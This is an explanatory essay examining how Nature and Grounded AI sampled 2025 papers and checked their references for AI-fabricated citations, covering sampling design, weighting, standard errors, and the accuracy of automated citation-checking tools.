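# How Nature sampled and checked 2025 papers for fabricated AI-generated references

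## What the analysis asked and what it reported

In April 2026 *Nature*'s news team, working with the British company Grounded AI, published an estimate of how many scholarly publications from 2025 cite work that does not exist. The main finding of the article, Naddaf and Quill's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature*, was that tens of thousands of publications from that year "might include invalid references generated by AI" (quoted in Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

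To call a reference fabricated and AI-generated is to claim that it does not lead to a real publication and that an AI program made it up. Anyone with access to a good library can test the first claim, but a single entry is rarely enough to establish the second. Topaz and colleagues, who audited biomedical papers for *The Lancet* that spring, left the second claim open. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), they also considered paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and deliberate manipulation as possible explanations. Nature's team and Grounded AI tried to distinguish AI errors from references with other causes.

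### What a reference is for

A reference is an entry in the list at the end of a scholarly paper. It gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages of an earlier work. A citation is the marker in the text that links a statement to the reference it relies on. Most people who write about fabricated references use the two words interchangeably.

The harm a false reference does depends on where it appears. In *Did you cite your sources?*, Cohen and Yagel (2026) examine the role of references in each section of a medical paper. In the introduction, references show what researchers already know and why the new study is worth doing. In the methods, they support the validity of a questionnaire or statistical procedure. False references do the most harm in review articles, where the cited papers are the data and an invented one corrupts the result.

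References also give researchers and journals credit. Databases such as Web of Science and Scopus count them, and the counts feed into a researcher's h-index and a journal's impact factor. Nick Morley explains in *The fake citation landscape* that a reference with the wrong details can drop out of the count, so the real author or journal loses credit. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that invented references disproportionately favour scholars who are already prominent, and men.

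Many references end in a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code such as 10.1002/cncy.22335 that should lead to one publication. The publisher registers the code with the paper's title, authors and journal, and a reader who enters it in a lookup service reaches the paper even if the publisher has moved its website. A working DOI does not prove that a reference is genuine. Morley found the code above in a reference to a paper about thyroid nodules in the journal *Cancer Cytopathology*. The code works, but it leads to a different article, and the cited paper does not appear to exist. A broken DOI does not prove that a reference is fabricated either, because someone may have mistyped the DOI of a real paper.

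Even so, references are an unusually good place to count AI errors. Most false statements in a scientific paper take an expert to find, and experts may disagree about them. But a reference names a journal, volume and page, so a reader can check whether the paper is there. Yin calls citations "a uniquely verifiable object" for this reason.

That convenience limits what the analysis can check. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of a reference into three questions: whether the cited work exists, whether the entry describes it correctly, and whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Nature's analysis covers the first and partly covers the second, so a real paper would pass even if it contradicted the claim it was cited to support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch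 that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Hosseini was speaking of the *Lancet* audit, but the remark applies equally to Nature's count.

### How a program comes to cite a paper nobody wrote

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text. The program writes by repeatedly producing a likely next fragment and adding it to the text so far.

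References are easy to produce this way because they follow such regular patterns. If a user asks for a source on thyroid nodules, the likely continuation is a surname common in that field, then a title in the field's vocabulary, a journal that prints such papers, and a volume number that fits the year. Each piece is plausible given the pieces before it, but the procedure doesn't check the finished reference against a catalogue of real papers. If the training text contained a famous paper's reference hundreds of times, the likeliest continuation will usually be correct. For an obscure paper, or a claim that no paper supports, it may be a blend of different references, which researchers call a hallucination.

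Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a way around this problem, in which the LLM never writes a full reference. A search first retrieves real documents, each with a fixed code, and the model writes only the code. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the stored record. According to Tay, this almost eliminates invented references, though the model can still misdescribe the cited document's contents.

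Without such a safeguard, error rates have been high and have varied widely by task. Cohen and Yagel cite a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 were fabricated, against 18% for GPT-4. Jung and colleagues report a rate of 28.6% for GPT-4 in a different test, based on the reference lists of published systematic reviews. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a rate of only 0.6% when researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with broad, established consensus. That is roughly what one would expect if the training text contains more correct references on well-studied subjects.

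In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders submitted 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 and received 2,736 references. Of these, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated, and slightly under half were correct in every detail. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every chat tool it covered except OpenEvidence, a medical tool that may take its citations from existing search features rather than generating them with an LLM.

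Newer models have since replaced these, but the older ones are the right comparison for papers published in 2025, because GPT-5 came out in August of that year, too late for most of them. Suppose an author pasted in thirty AI-generated references without checking them, and each had a 7.13% chance of being fabricated, the orthopaedic rate. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one fabrication would be 1 − (1 − 0.0713)³⁰, or about 89%. Fabrications probably cluster on obscure topics, which would make the real chance somewhat lower but still large. The team confirmed fabrications in fewer than 2% of publications, so few authors can be working this way unless editors remove most of the fakes before print or the team missed them.

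### Invalid references and composite ones

An invalid reference cites a publication that does not seem to exist. Morley gives the example of an article on Springer's website that cites a 2021 paper by "Holder, T., et al." in *Nature Communications*, on momentum-space topology in materials. A physicist called Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related subjects, which makes the entry very persuasive to a specialist. Morley could not find the paper in the journal, and a wider search for the title found nothing similar.

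The definition needs the word "seem" because a failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated. Databases have patchy coverage of books, websites and smaller journals, and a translated title may not match any record. Jung and colleagues advise editors to check by hand when an automated search fails, rather than treat the failure as evidence of fabrication.

Many invalid references are composite references, assembled from pieces of real publications, such as real authors with an invented title. Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations. In the passage of the Nature article that Longreads reproduces, Shockman says such an entry "looks real to a human being". In other cases, according to Kathryn Weber-Boer of the London company Digital Science, every component is made up. Weber-Boer adds that AI also generates fake DOIs and attaches them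 to otherwise genuine references.

Composite references, which combine details from different real publications, make the category hard to define. One of Morley's examples credits a 2017 paper in *Diabetes*, on human beige fat cells, to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur. The paper is real, but Guénantin, Briand, Capel and others wrote it. Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur did publish together, on a different subject, in *Cell* in 2007. The reference points to an existing publication if judged by its title, but not if judged by its author list. Morley describes the whole range from real to fake as "a blurry continuum", so a team that counts invalid references has to choose a threshold. The published accounts of Nature's analysis do not specify the threshold it used.

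### Who did the work, and what they stood to gain

Grounded AI sells a citation checker called Veracity. According to Northern Data Group's *Meet the startups*, the product began as a proof of concept that sat between AI systems and their users and checked facts. The company has since concentrated on scholarly publishing. Veracity looks for retracted papers, mismatched details such as DOIs and years, sources that an editor would struggle to verify, and signs that a source does not support the claim it is cited for, according to SciFlow (2026), which makes writing software for academics. In March 2026, weeks before the Nature article, SciFlow announced that it would build Veracity into its software, with the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association as pilot customers. Eleven publishers and software vendors use the tool, according to Knowledgespeak's *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI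 to strengthen citation verification*.

The company that helped to measure the problem also sells a remedy for it. ALPSP's *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity* quotes Shockman as saying that "every document submission platform needs a robust citation verification system". A larger count is good for that business. This may explain why Nature's journalists wrote of tens of thousands of publications, while Morley (2026), Grounded AI's head of product, wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, a short post about the same work.

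*Nature* also has an interest in the result, because its publisher, Springer Nature, is one of the five whose papers were sampled, along with Elsevier, Sage, Taylor & Francis, and Wiley. A publisher would rather see a low count, at least for its own journals. The vendor's interest is the opposite, which is some reassurance, but the two do not cancel out. Neither interest shows that anyone bent the result, but both make the borderline decisions important. Counting more composite references as fabricated would suit the vendor and counting fewer would suit the publisher, so a reader needs to know which rule the team applied and who applied it.

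### The four steps and their numbers

The analysis went from a sample to an estimate for a whole year in four steps:

1. The team took a little over 4,000 publications from 2025, all from the five publishers.
2. It checked their references for entries that match no real publication. To learn which errors are typical of AI, Grounded AI also studied 20,000 papers that it had generated with ChatGPT.
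3. It confirmed that 65 of the publications contained at least one invalid reference.
4. It extended that result to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, which gave a total of more than 110,000.

The figure of 65 counts publications rather than references, so it does not show how bad each one is. Retraction Watch reported that Waite, a hospital librarian, found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature journal article about bowel surgery did not exist. That article would add one to a count of this kind, as would a sound paper with one invented reference among eighty.

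The sample size, the 65 and the 7 million all come from a machine-written summary on The Slop, a site that describes itself as an AI newsroom. The human-written accounts support the outline but not these numbers. Badalova and Mayr and Retraction Watch give only the "tens of thousands", while Morley confirms the collaboration, the five publishers and the 20,000 generated papers. The figures are consistent with one another, since 65 in 4,000, applied to 7 million, comes to about 114,000. That makes a garbled number less likely, but it doesn't show that the summary described the method correctly.

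This account of the method therefore relies on reports of the analysis and on Grounded AI's own statements, not on the Nature article itself. These sources give the least detail about the analysis's design. They do not explain how the team chose the 4,000 publications, or whether it balanced them by field, journal or article type. They do not name the databases or software used for the checks, or give the number of references checked or the number of papers flagged automatically before manual review. They also do not identify who confirmed the 65 cases, what rule was used, or how many cases came from each of the five publishers.

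## Drawing a sample of 2025 papers

Nobody could check the references of every 2025 publication by hand, so the team relied on a sample. Sampling works best with a simple random sample, in which every publication has the same chance of selection. The rate of fabrication in such a sample differs from the rate in the whole literature only by chance, and a short formula gives how large that difference is likely to be.

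No complete list of a year's publications exists, so researchers draw from whatever list they can get, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A publication missing from the frame can't enter the sample, however large the sample is.

### The list to draw from

One obvious sampling frame is the database of Crossref, where scholarly publishers register DOIs. Crossref (2026) reported about 184 million records in late May, including 124 million from journals and 10 million from conferences. The records do not contain the papers' text. According to Crossref's instructions for its public interface, users can filter records by publication date, keep only those with reference lists, and request a random selection. A researcher could draw 4,000 papers from 2025 quite quickly and publish their DOIs so that others could check the same papers.

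This frame's weakness is that Crossref has a paper's reference list only if the publisher deposited it. According to Crossref's blog, close to half of all records have no reference information, or too little to link them to the works they cite. The share is probably lower for recent journal articles. *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata* found that the availability of reference lists and other details had improved over time, at least for journal articles, but that many publishers still needed to improve. Yin ran into this gap with SSRN, a repository of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Crossref had reference lists for 421,698 of SSRN's 738,379 papers, or 57%. If AI was used differently in the other 43%, the estimate for SSRN is off by an unknown amount.

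A full-text archive avoids this problem. PubMed Central, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, stores complete papers, so a checker can see each reference and the sentence that cites it. Yin drew a random 10% of the 2020 to 2025 papers in the archive's open access subset, or 374,807 papers. The archive had recently begun to include preprints (papers posted before peer review), and Yin removed these so that a change in the mix of papers would not look like a change in the error rate.

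But PubMed Central is mostly biomedical, and its open access subset excludes paywalled papers. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch pointed to a 2025 article in *Applied Materials Today* with at least nine references that appear to be AI inventions, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The article is paywalled and not in PubMed, so an audit of PubMed Central could not have included it. But its reference list is in Crossref and Elsevier publishes the journal, so a sample from the five publishers could have.

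The choice of frame can make a large difference to the result. For August 2025, Yin estimated that 1.91% of references on SSRN were invented, against 0.27% in PubMed Central, a sevenfold difference with the same method in the same month. (These are reference-level rates, meaning shares of all references, so they can't be compared directly with the 65 in about 4,000, which is a paper-level rate.)

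The reports of Nature's analysis do not identify the list of publications from which the sample was drawn or define what counted as a publication. The definition matters because a letter or editorial without references cannot contain an invalid one. If a tenth of the sample had no references, a rate of 1.6% across the whole sample would mean a rate of about 1.8% among the papers with references.

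### Why five publishers, and what they leave out

Restricting the sample to five publishers was practical because the team had only five websites to deal with and five press offices to ask for comment. Spokespeople for all five publishers said they would investigate the flagged publications, according to The Slop.

Sampling from the five publishers probably also made the references easier to check. Morley recommends testing a doubtful reference by opening the journal's page for the volume and issue it names, but warns that translations and less accessible journals can mislead the checker. Papers in large international journals probably cite such sources less often than papers in, say, a regional Indonesian journal, so the sample should contain fewer real references that look invented.

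Sampling only five publishers leaves out most of the literature. Morley calls them the "top 5 publishers", but the share of articles held by the largest publishers depends on the database. Van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière (2024), in *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database*, compared three databases of journal articles. In Web of Science, which selects its journals, the five largest publishers had 59% of the articles in 2021. They had only 37% in Dimensions and 38% in OpenAlex, which include far more small journals. Those five included the open access publisher MDPI where Nature's five included Sage, so Nature's group must have had a somewhat smaller share.

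The missing part of the literature also differs from the sampled part. Van Bellen and colleagues found that researchers in most countries publish more than half of their natural and medical science articles with the five largest publishers, but the share is only 28% for Russia and 14% for Indonesia. In the social sciences, those two countries' shares fall to 11% and 5%. Many conferences are missing too, which matters most in computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education papers from the Association for Computing Machinery, which is not one of the five. It found that 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference had at least one hallucinated reference.

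If the rest of the literature had the same rate as the five publishers, leaving it out would not bias the estimate. Suppose the five publish 35% of all papers and have a rate of 1.6%. If the rate elsewhere were twice as high, the overall rate would be about 2.6%, and if it were half as high, about 1.1%. The Slop calls the true figure "almost certainly higher" than the estimate, because large publishers have more resources for screening.

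The evidence for the screening argument is mixed. Yin traced 2,241 biology preprints with unverifiable references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This suggests that differences in screening between publishers matter little, but the comparison covers only papers that reached print, and an editor may reject a paper with fake references instead of removing the references. The Slop reports that Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal, told Nature of rejecting a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January for this reason. Some of those authors presumably then submit to another journal.

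Two other findings suggest a higher rate outside the five publishers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit were disproportionately in large open access journals and publishers, and one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. But Topaz did not name these publishers, and some of the concentration may be within Nature's five, because the traditional houses also have large open access businesses (Wiley bought the open access publisher Hindawi, for example). Yin also found markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science than elsewhere, and according to van Bellen and colleagues, small publishers have expanded most in the social sciences and humanities.

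However, small or obscure journals are not always worse. When Yin sorted biomedical journals by impact, the bottom tenth had the highest rates and the top tenth the lowest, with no steady trend in between. The true rate is probably higher than the rate for the five publishers, but "almost certainly" is too strong.

### Equal or proportional numbers

The team also had to decide whether to take the same number of papers from all five publishers or more from the larger ones. The choice changes the result whenever the share of papers with an invalid reference differs between publishers. In an invented example, a researcher draws 4,000 papers by each method from publishers A to E, which differ in size and in that share.

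| Publisher | Share of output | True rate | Affected papers, equal sample | Affected papers, proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3% | 24 of 800 | 12 of 400 |
| B | 10% | 2% | 16 of 800 | 8 of 400 |
| C | 40% | 1% | 8 of 800 | 16 of 1,600 |
| D | 20% | 1% | 8 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| E | 20% | 1% | 8 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| All | 100% | 1.3% | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) | 52 of 4,000 (1.3%) |

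The equal sample gives 1.6%, which is too high because A and B supply 40% of the sample but only 20% of the literature. The proportional sample gives the correct 1.3%.

Equal samples still have a use. They provide more papers from the small publishers, which makes it easier to compare one publisher with another. The researcher can also correct the overall figure afterwards by weighting, which means multiplying each publisher's rate by its share of output and adding up the results:

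0.1 × 3% + 0.1 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.3%

The error can also go in the other direction. If C, the largest publisher, had the 3% rate, D had 2% and the other three had 1%, the equal sample would again contain 64 affected papers, but the weighted rate would be 2.0%. The same count can therefore result from different true rates, depending on which publishers the affected papers came from.

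This matters for the real analysis because its count of 65 is almost the same as the 64 in the example, and its publishers also differ in size. The published accounts mention no weighting. They also omit each publisher's sample size and number of confirmed cases, so a reader can't tell whether 65 in 4,000 needs a correction.

### How many papers

Even a perfectly designed sample will be a little off by chance. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate. For a simple random sample it is

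√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of papers. At a true rate of 1.6%, a sample of 400 papers has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The researcher would expect six or seven affected papers, but could easily find four or nine, which would put the rate at 1% or at more than 2%. With 4,000 papers the standard error falls to 0.2 points. The expected count is then 64, and a typical result lies within about eight of it.

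Precision improves slowly because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Ten times as many papers reduced it by a factor of about three, and halving it to 0.1 points would have required 16,000 papers. A larger sample also produces more suspect references to check by hand, so 4,000 papers seems a reasonable sample size.

If a sample is random, the size of the whole literature has little effect on its precision. A random sample of 4,000 is about as precise for 7 million publications as for 700,000.

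A sample of this size is much less informative about individual publishers. If 1% of a publisher's papers are affected, the team would expect to find eight in a sample of 800, give or take three, so one publisher could show twice the rate of another by chance.

The formula also assumes that the team drew each paper independently. Suppose it had instead picked 200 journals and taken 20 papers from each. Papers in the same journal share editors, subjects and screening, so the twentieth paper adds less information than the first. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the square of the standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of papers per journal and ρ measures how alike papers in the same journal are, from 0 (no more alike than any two papers) to 1 (identical). With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the standard error rises from 0.2 to about 0.28 points.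 The confidence interval around the final estimate would widen in the same proportion.

The standard error also doesn't include errors from the sampling frame or from missing weights. In the example of publishers A to E, the equal sample was wrong by 0.3 points, and a sample of 40,000 papers drawn the same way would have been wrong by the same amount.

### Which months

The rate of invented references was rising quickly during 2025, so a paper's month of publication matters. In the *Lancet* audit, the number of fabricated references was about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 51.3 by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. A paper with 18 fabricated references adds 18 to this count. Yin found the rate still rising in August 2025 in all four collections studied.

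Suppose the share of affected papers rose evenly from 1.0% in January to 2.2% in December, with the same number of papers each month. The year's average would be 1.6%. A sample from January to March would give about 1.1%, and one from October to December about 2.1%. Either would be wrong by half a percentage point, more than twice the standard error of a 4,000-paper sample.

A random draw from the whole year's papers avoids this, because each month is represented roughly in proportion to its output. To guarantee those proportions, a researcher can set the number of papers from each month in advance. Both methods need a rule for dating papers, since many appear online months before they are in an issue.

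A sample drawn before the year is over also misses the last months, when the rate is highest. Yin's data ended in August 2025, so Yin fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts to project the rest of the year. Nature published its analysis in April 2026, late enough to have covered all twelve months, but the available accounts do not give the date the team drew its sample or how it spread the papers over the year.

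## Checking each reference against real records

If the 4,000 publications had 40 references each, the team would have had 160,000 to check. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Software therefore had to check the references first and flag the ones that people should look at.

The published accounts of the analysis do not name this software, but several groups have built tools for the same job and explained how they work. Though they differ in detail, these tools all extract the reference list, split each entry into its parts, search for a matching record and compare the entry with that record.

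### Extracting the reference list

Most papers circulate as PDFs, which store the position of each character on the page but often not which part of the text it belongs to. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that locates the reference section and rejoins entries split by a line or page break. To separate the title from the authors and journal, the tool then uses a small trained model that labels each word as part of one of 18 fields, such as author, title, volume or pages. A fixed rule like "the title follows the year" would fail when a journal prints the year last.

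Mistakes at this stage can make real references look fabricated. İlter (2026) describes such a case in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. In the first version of the paper, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. İlter then repeated the audit using reference lists from the papers' source files instead of the PDFs, and found that none of the 939 citations behind the original figure were fabricated.

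The original program had raised hundreds of false alarms. It had copied too much text when it read DOIs, which turned valid codes into invalid ones, and it had extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. The original program had missed most of these, because nine were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

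A team can avoid many of these errors by starting from structured data, in which the title and authors are already in separate fields. Some publishers deposit reference lists with Crossref in this form. It is unclear from the accounts of Nature's analysis whether its team worked from PDFs or structured data.

### Why a DOI test fails in both directions

Entering a reference's DOI to see whether it leads anywhere is the quickest test, but it misses many fabricated references because their DOIs work, including the one for the thyroid paper that Morley could not find. Tech.co's *Study* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote 176 citations on mental health topics, about a fifth of them fabricated. More than 94% of the fabricated ones had a DOI, and 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a check for dead links would have passed those references.

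Morley also found a dentistry article that cites a real paper but gives an invalid DOI for it. The paper is a 2022 trial in *Clinical Oral Investigations* by Miranda, Hoeppner, Garbelini and others on LED light as a treatment for sensitivity after tooth bleaching. Morley's list of possible causes includes a typing mistake, an AI error, software that misread the page, and a DOI that has since become obsolete. Morley concludes that a valid DOI is "necessary" but "not sufficient" for a valid reference. However, the bleaching trial suggests that a valid DOI isn't necessary, at least if a valid reference means one that cites an existing paper.

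Many references have no DOI. According to Badalova and Mayr, the *Lancet* audit covered 125.6 million references but verified only the roughly 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number, leaving 23% unchecked.

Fetching the record behind the DOI and comparing it with the entry is more useful, and it exposes the thyroid reference at once. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with an extra step for such cases. If a web link or an arXiv preprint number leads to a real paper whose title does not resemble the cited one, an LLM reviews the match a second time before the tool assigns a label.

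### Searching by title

When the DOI is missing or doubtful, most tools search by title. Sakai and colleagues explain that the other details vary too much. Authors' names may be shortened to initials or "et al.", journal names have several abbreviations, and page numbers are often missing, but the title usually appears in full.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes one such search. The tool sends the entry to Crossref and takes up to three candidate records. If Crossref returns nothing, the tool tries Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's index of more than 200 million papers. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100, or any detail looks wrong, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue that combines several others, and compares the author lists from all three databases.

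CiteCheck searches the same three databases and can then search the web. RefChecker, which Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built for *Phantom References* to audit papers from four computer science conferences, can also search the web. A web search can find a government report or an old book that has no database record. An extra database may help less than its size suggests, because the databases overlap. For example, OpenAlex takes some of its records from Crossref, so a paper missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other.

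The program then needs a measure of how closely two titles agree. CheckIfExist, CiteCheck and HalluCiteChecker all use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer title gives a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title)

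HalluCiteChecker matches a reference to a paper only if their titles are at least 90% similar. A one-letter typo in an 80-character title leaves a similarity of almost 99%, so the program still finds the paper. A higher threshold would reject more real references with small errors, and a lower one would accept more invented titles that resemble real ones.

No similarity threshold classifies every pair of titles correctly. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, compare two pairs of book titles. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are the same book, titled differently in different countries, while *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* and *The Girl with the Golden Tattoo* are different works. By the formula above, ignoring capitals and apostrophes, the Harry Potter titles differ by 8 edits in 39 characters,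 a similarity of 79%. The *Dragon Tattoo* and *Golden Tattoo* titles differ by 5 edits in 31 characters, a similarity of 84%. Any threshold low enough to match the Harry Potter titles would therefore also match the two different books.

### Comparing authors, journal and year

Even a perfect title match does not settle the matter. Morley's *Diabetes* reference, for example, credits a real paper to the wrong authors. When the title matches well and the authors do not, CheckIfExist calculates its confidence as

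title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

where author similarity is the percentage of the real authors' surnames that appear in the entry. The *Diabetes* reference has the right title and none of the real authors, so it scores 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. The tool then deducts 20 points for an author mismatch and a further 10 to 20 for each name that appears to be invented.

The tools would classify this reference differently:

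- HalluCiteChecker compares only titles by default, so it would accept the reference if the paper were in its database.
- CiteCheck has three labels, "exact", "minor" and "major". By its definitions this is a minor hallucination, because the intended paper exists and some of the details are wrong.
- RefChecker's definition of a hallucinated citation includes a substantial mismatch in the author list, so the reference would count.
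- GPTZero's checker labels a reference "fake" if either the title or the authors fail to match, so it would count there too.

RefChecker and GPTZero treat a wrong journal as less serious than wrong authors. Morley found a reference that places a real paper by Kramer and Boelk, on family conflict in hospice care, in a social work journal instead of the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*, where it appeared. RefChecker's definition excludes such differences, and GPTZero's rules would label the reference as real with minor issues. The distinction is sensible because a person can easily copy the wrong journal name from a neighbouring entry but is much less likely to replace a whole author list by accident.

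Automatic comparison of authors can also miss fabricated references. In İlter's second audit, nine of the 13 fabricated references combined a real paper's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of these had the real paper's arXiv number. The automatic comparison flagged only two of the nine.

To deal with such problems, CiteCheck has an LLM compare the entry with the closest record. The LLM scores their agreement from 0 to 10 and lists the main differences. A score of 7.25 or more means "exact", below 1.25 means "major", and anything between means "minor". Khajavi and colleagues chose these cut-offs using 190 citations and then tested the tool on 792 others.

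The search matters more than the LLM's own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, classified 70.1% of the test citations correctly without web access and 81.6% with it. CiteCheck, which combined the same model with database searches and fixed cut-offs, reached 88.9%. The Decoder reports that another general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did worse in a different test, flagging nearly half of the legitimate citations.

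CiteCheck was nearly perfect at recognising entirely invented references and made most of its errors on real ones with altered details. But an LLM had generated the fakes on request, all the citations were from physics, and 85% of the originals were on arXiv, where they are easy to find. A sociology paper that cites books and government reports would be a much harder test.

### What is known about Veracity

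Grounded AI's public descriptions of its checker, Veracity, are far less detailed. Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, announced that the tool would become part of ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle submissions. According to the announcement, Veracity checks details including authors, journal names, DOIs and dates. Knowledgespeak adds that it flags citations that do not resolve to a source, and reports that Wendy Patterson of the Beilstein-Institut, which uses the tool, described it as "semi-automated".

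Morley says Veracity automatically found all of the published examples, so it must compare authors and journals as well as titles, and it can't rely only on whether DOIs work. The open tools do roughly the same checks. This makes Veracity a plausible tool for Nature's analysis, if the team used it.

These descriptions all omit which databases Veracity searches, how similar two titles must be to match, how it weighs a wrong author against a wrong year, and how often it flags a real reference. Morley's examples don't help with the last point because they are all successes, which a program that flagged every reference would also have found.

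Commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPTZero also sells a citation checker and has published its classification rules and test results. Under one rule that is especially useful for an audit, the checker labels a reference "unknown" rather than "fake" if the entry makes clear that the source is not online, as with a private letter or unpublished lecture notes. İlter's second audit also never counted a failed search as proof that a paper did not exist.

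### How often the open tools are wrong

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. The table shows each tool's results. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the tool's flags that were correct.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Flags that were correct |
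|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 problematic references. HalRef's flags were about as accurate in this test as picking references at random, which would have turned up a problematic one 32% of the time.

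Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to several causes. The tools misread PDFs and were sensitive to the formatting of BibTeX files, a common format for reference data. The databases they used had gaps, and some of the services they depend on restrict access. Several tools also need other programs that users must set up correctly.

The designs of some tools suggest more specific explanations. By default, HalluCiteChecker searches only arXiv and two computing collections, the ACL Anthology and DBLP, so it would flag most references in an ordinary medical paper. It also compares only titles, so it can't detect a real title with the wrong authors, which may explain some of its 15 misses. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences and may have misread other documents.

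The results are a rough guide at best. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, so a quirk in that document could have changed the ranking. "Problematic" is also much broader than "invalid", since it includes wrong DOIs and inconsistencies in publication status. RefChecker issues warnings about small errors as well as verdicts on hallucination, and Badalova and Mayr do not say whether a warning counted as a flag. If warnings did count, RefChecker would call real papers fabricated less often than the 36 false alarms suggest.

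GPTZero's own test of its checker gave a far better result, with only 2 of 419 real references (0.5%) labelled as fake. The company counted only outright "fake" verdicts as errors. Another 26 references were labelled partial matches and two "unknown". If an auditor had to look at all 30, 7% of the real references would need checking.

### Why most flags would still be wrong

Badalova and Mayr's test was in one respect much easier than a real audit, because almost a third of their references were problematic. Russinovich and colleagues found that hallucinated references usually made up less than 1% of the total, even in computer science. When fabrications are this rare, even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms.

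Take the 160,000 references again, and assume that 160 of them, or one in a thousand, are invalid. Assume also that the software catches all 160 and wrongly flags just 1% of the real ones. Since there are 159,840 real references, that 1% amounts to about 1,600 false positives (real references wrongly flagged as invalid). The software has then raised about 1,760 flags, of which 160 are correct:

160 / 1,760 ≈ 9%

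The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At GPTZero's 0.5%, about 800 flags would be wrong and 17% of all flags would be correct. At the 51% that RefChecker showed in Badalova and Mayr's test, about 81,000 flags would be wrong and only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one real reference in a thousand. Showing that a tool is this accurate takes a large test. With two errors in 419, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.7%, or from about 100 to 2,700 wrong flags in this example.

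The problem looks worse if you count papers, as Nature did, instead of references. If each of a paper's 40 references has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The software would flag about 1,300 of the 4,000 papers even if every reference were real. False alarms probably cluster in papers that cite many books or foreign-language sources, so the number flagged would be lower, but it could still be many times the 65 papers the team confirmed.

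A second automated check can remove many of the wrong flags. If a web search cleared nine out of ten of the 1,600 wrong flags, 160 would remain, and half of all the flags would be correct. This is why RefChecker searches the web only for entries that its databases cannot resolve. Russinovich and colleagues report that one large scan cost about four cents per paper. At that rate, checking 4,000 papers would cost $160.

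Most suspicious references are probably not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most suspicious references in the computing education literature were valid variants, mismatched details or ordinary citation irregularities. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, were hallucinated.

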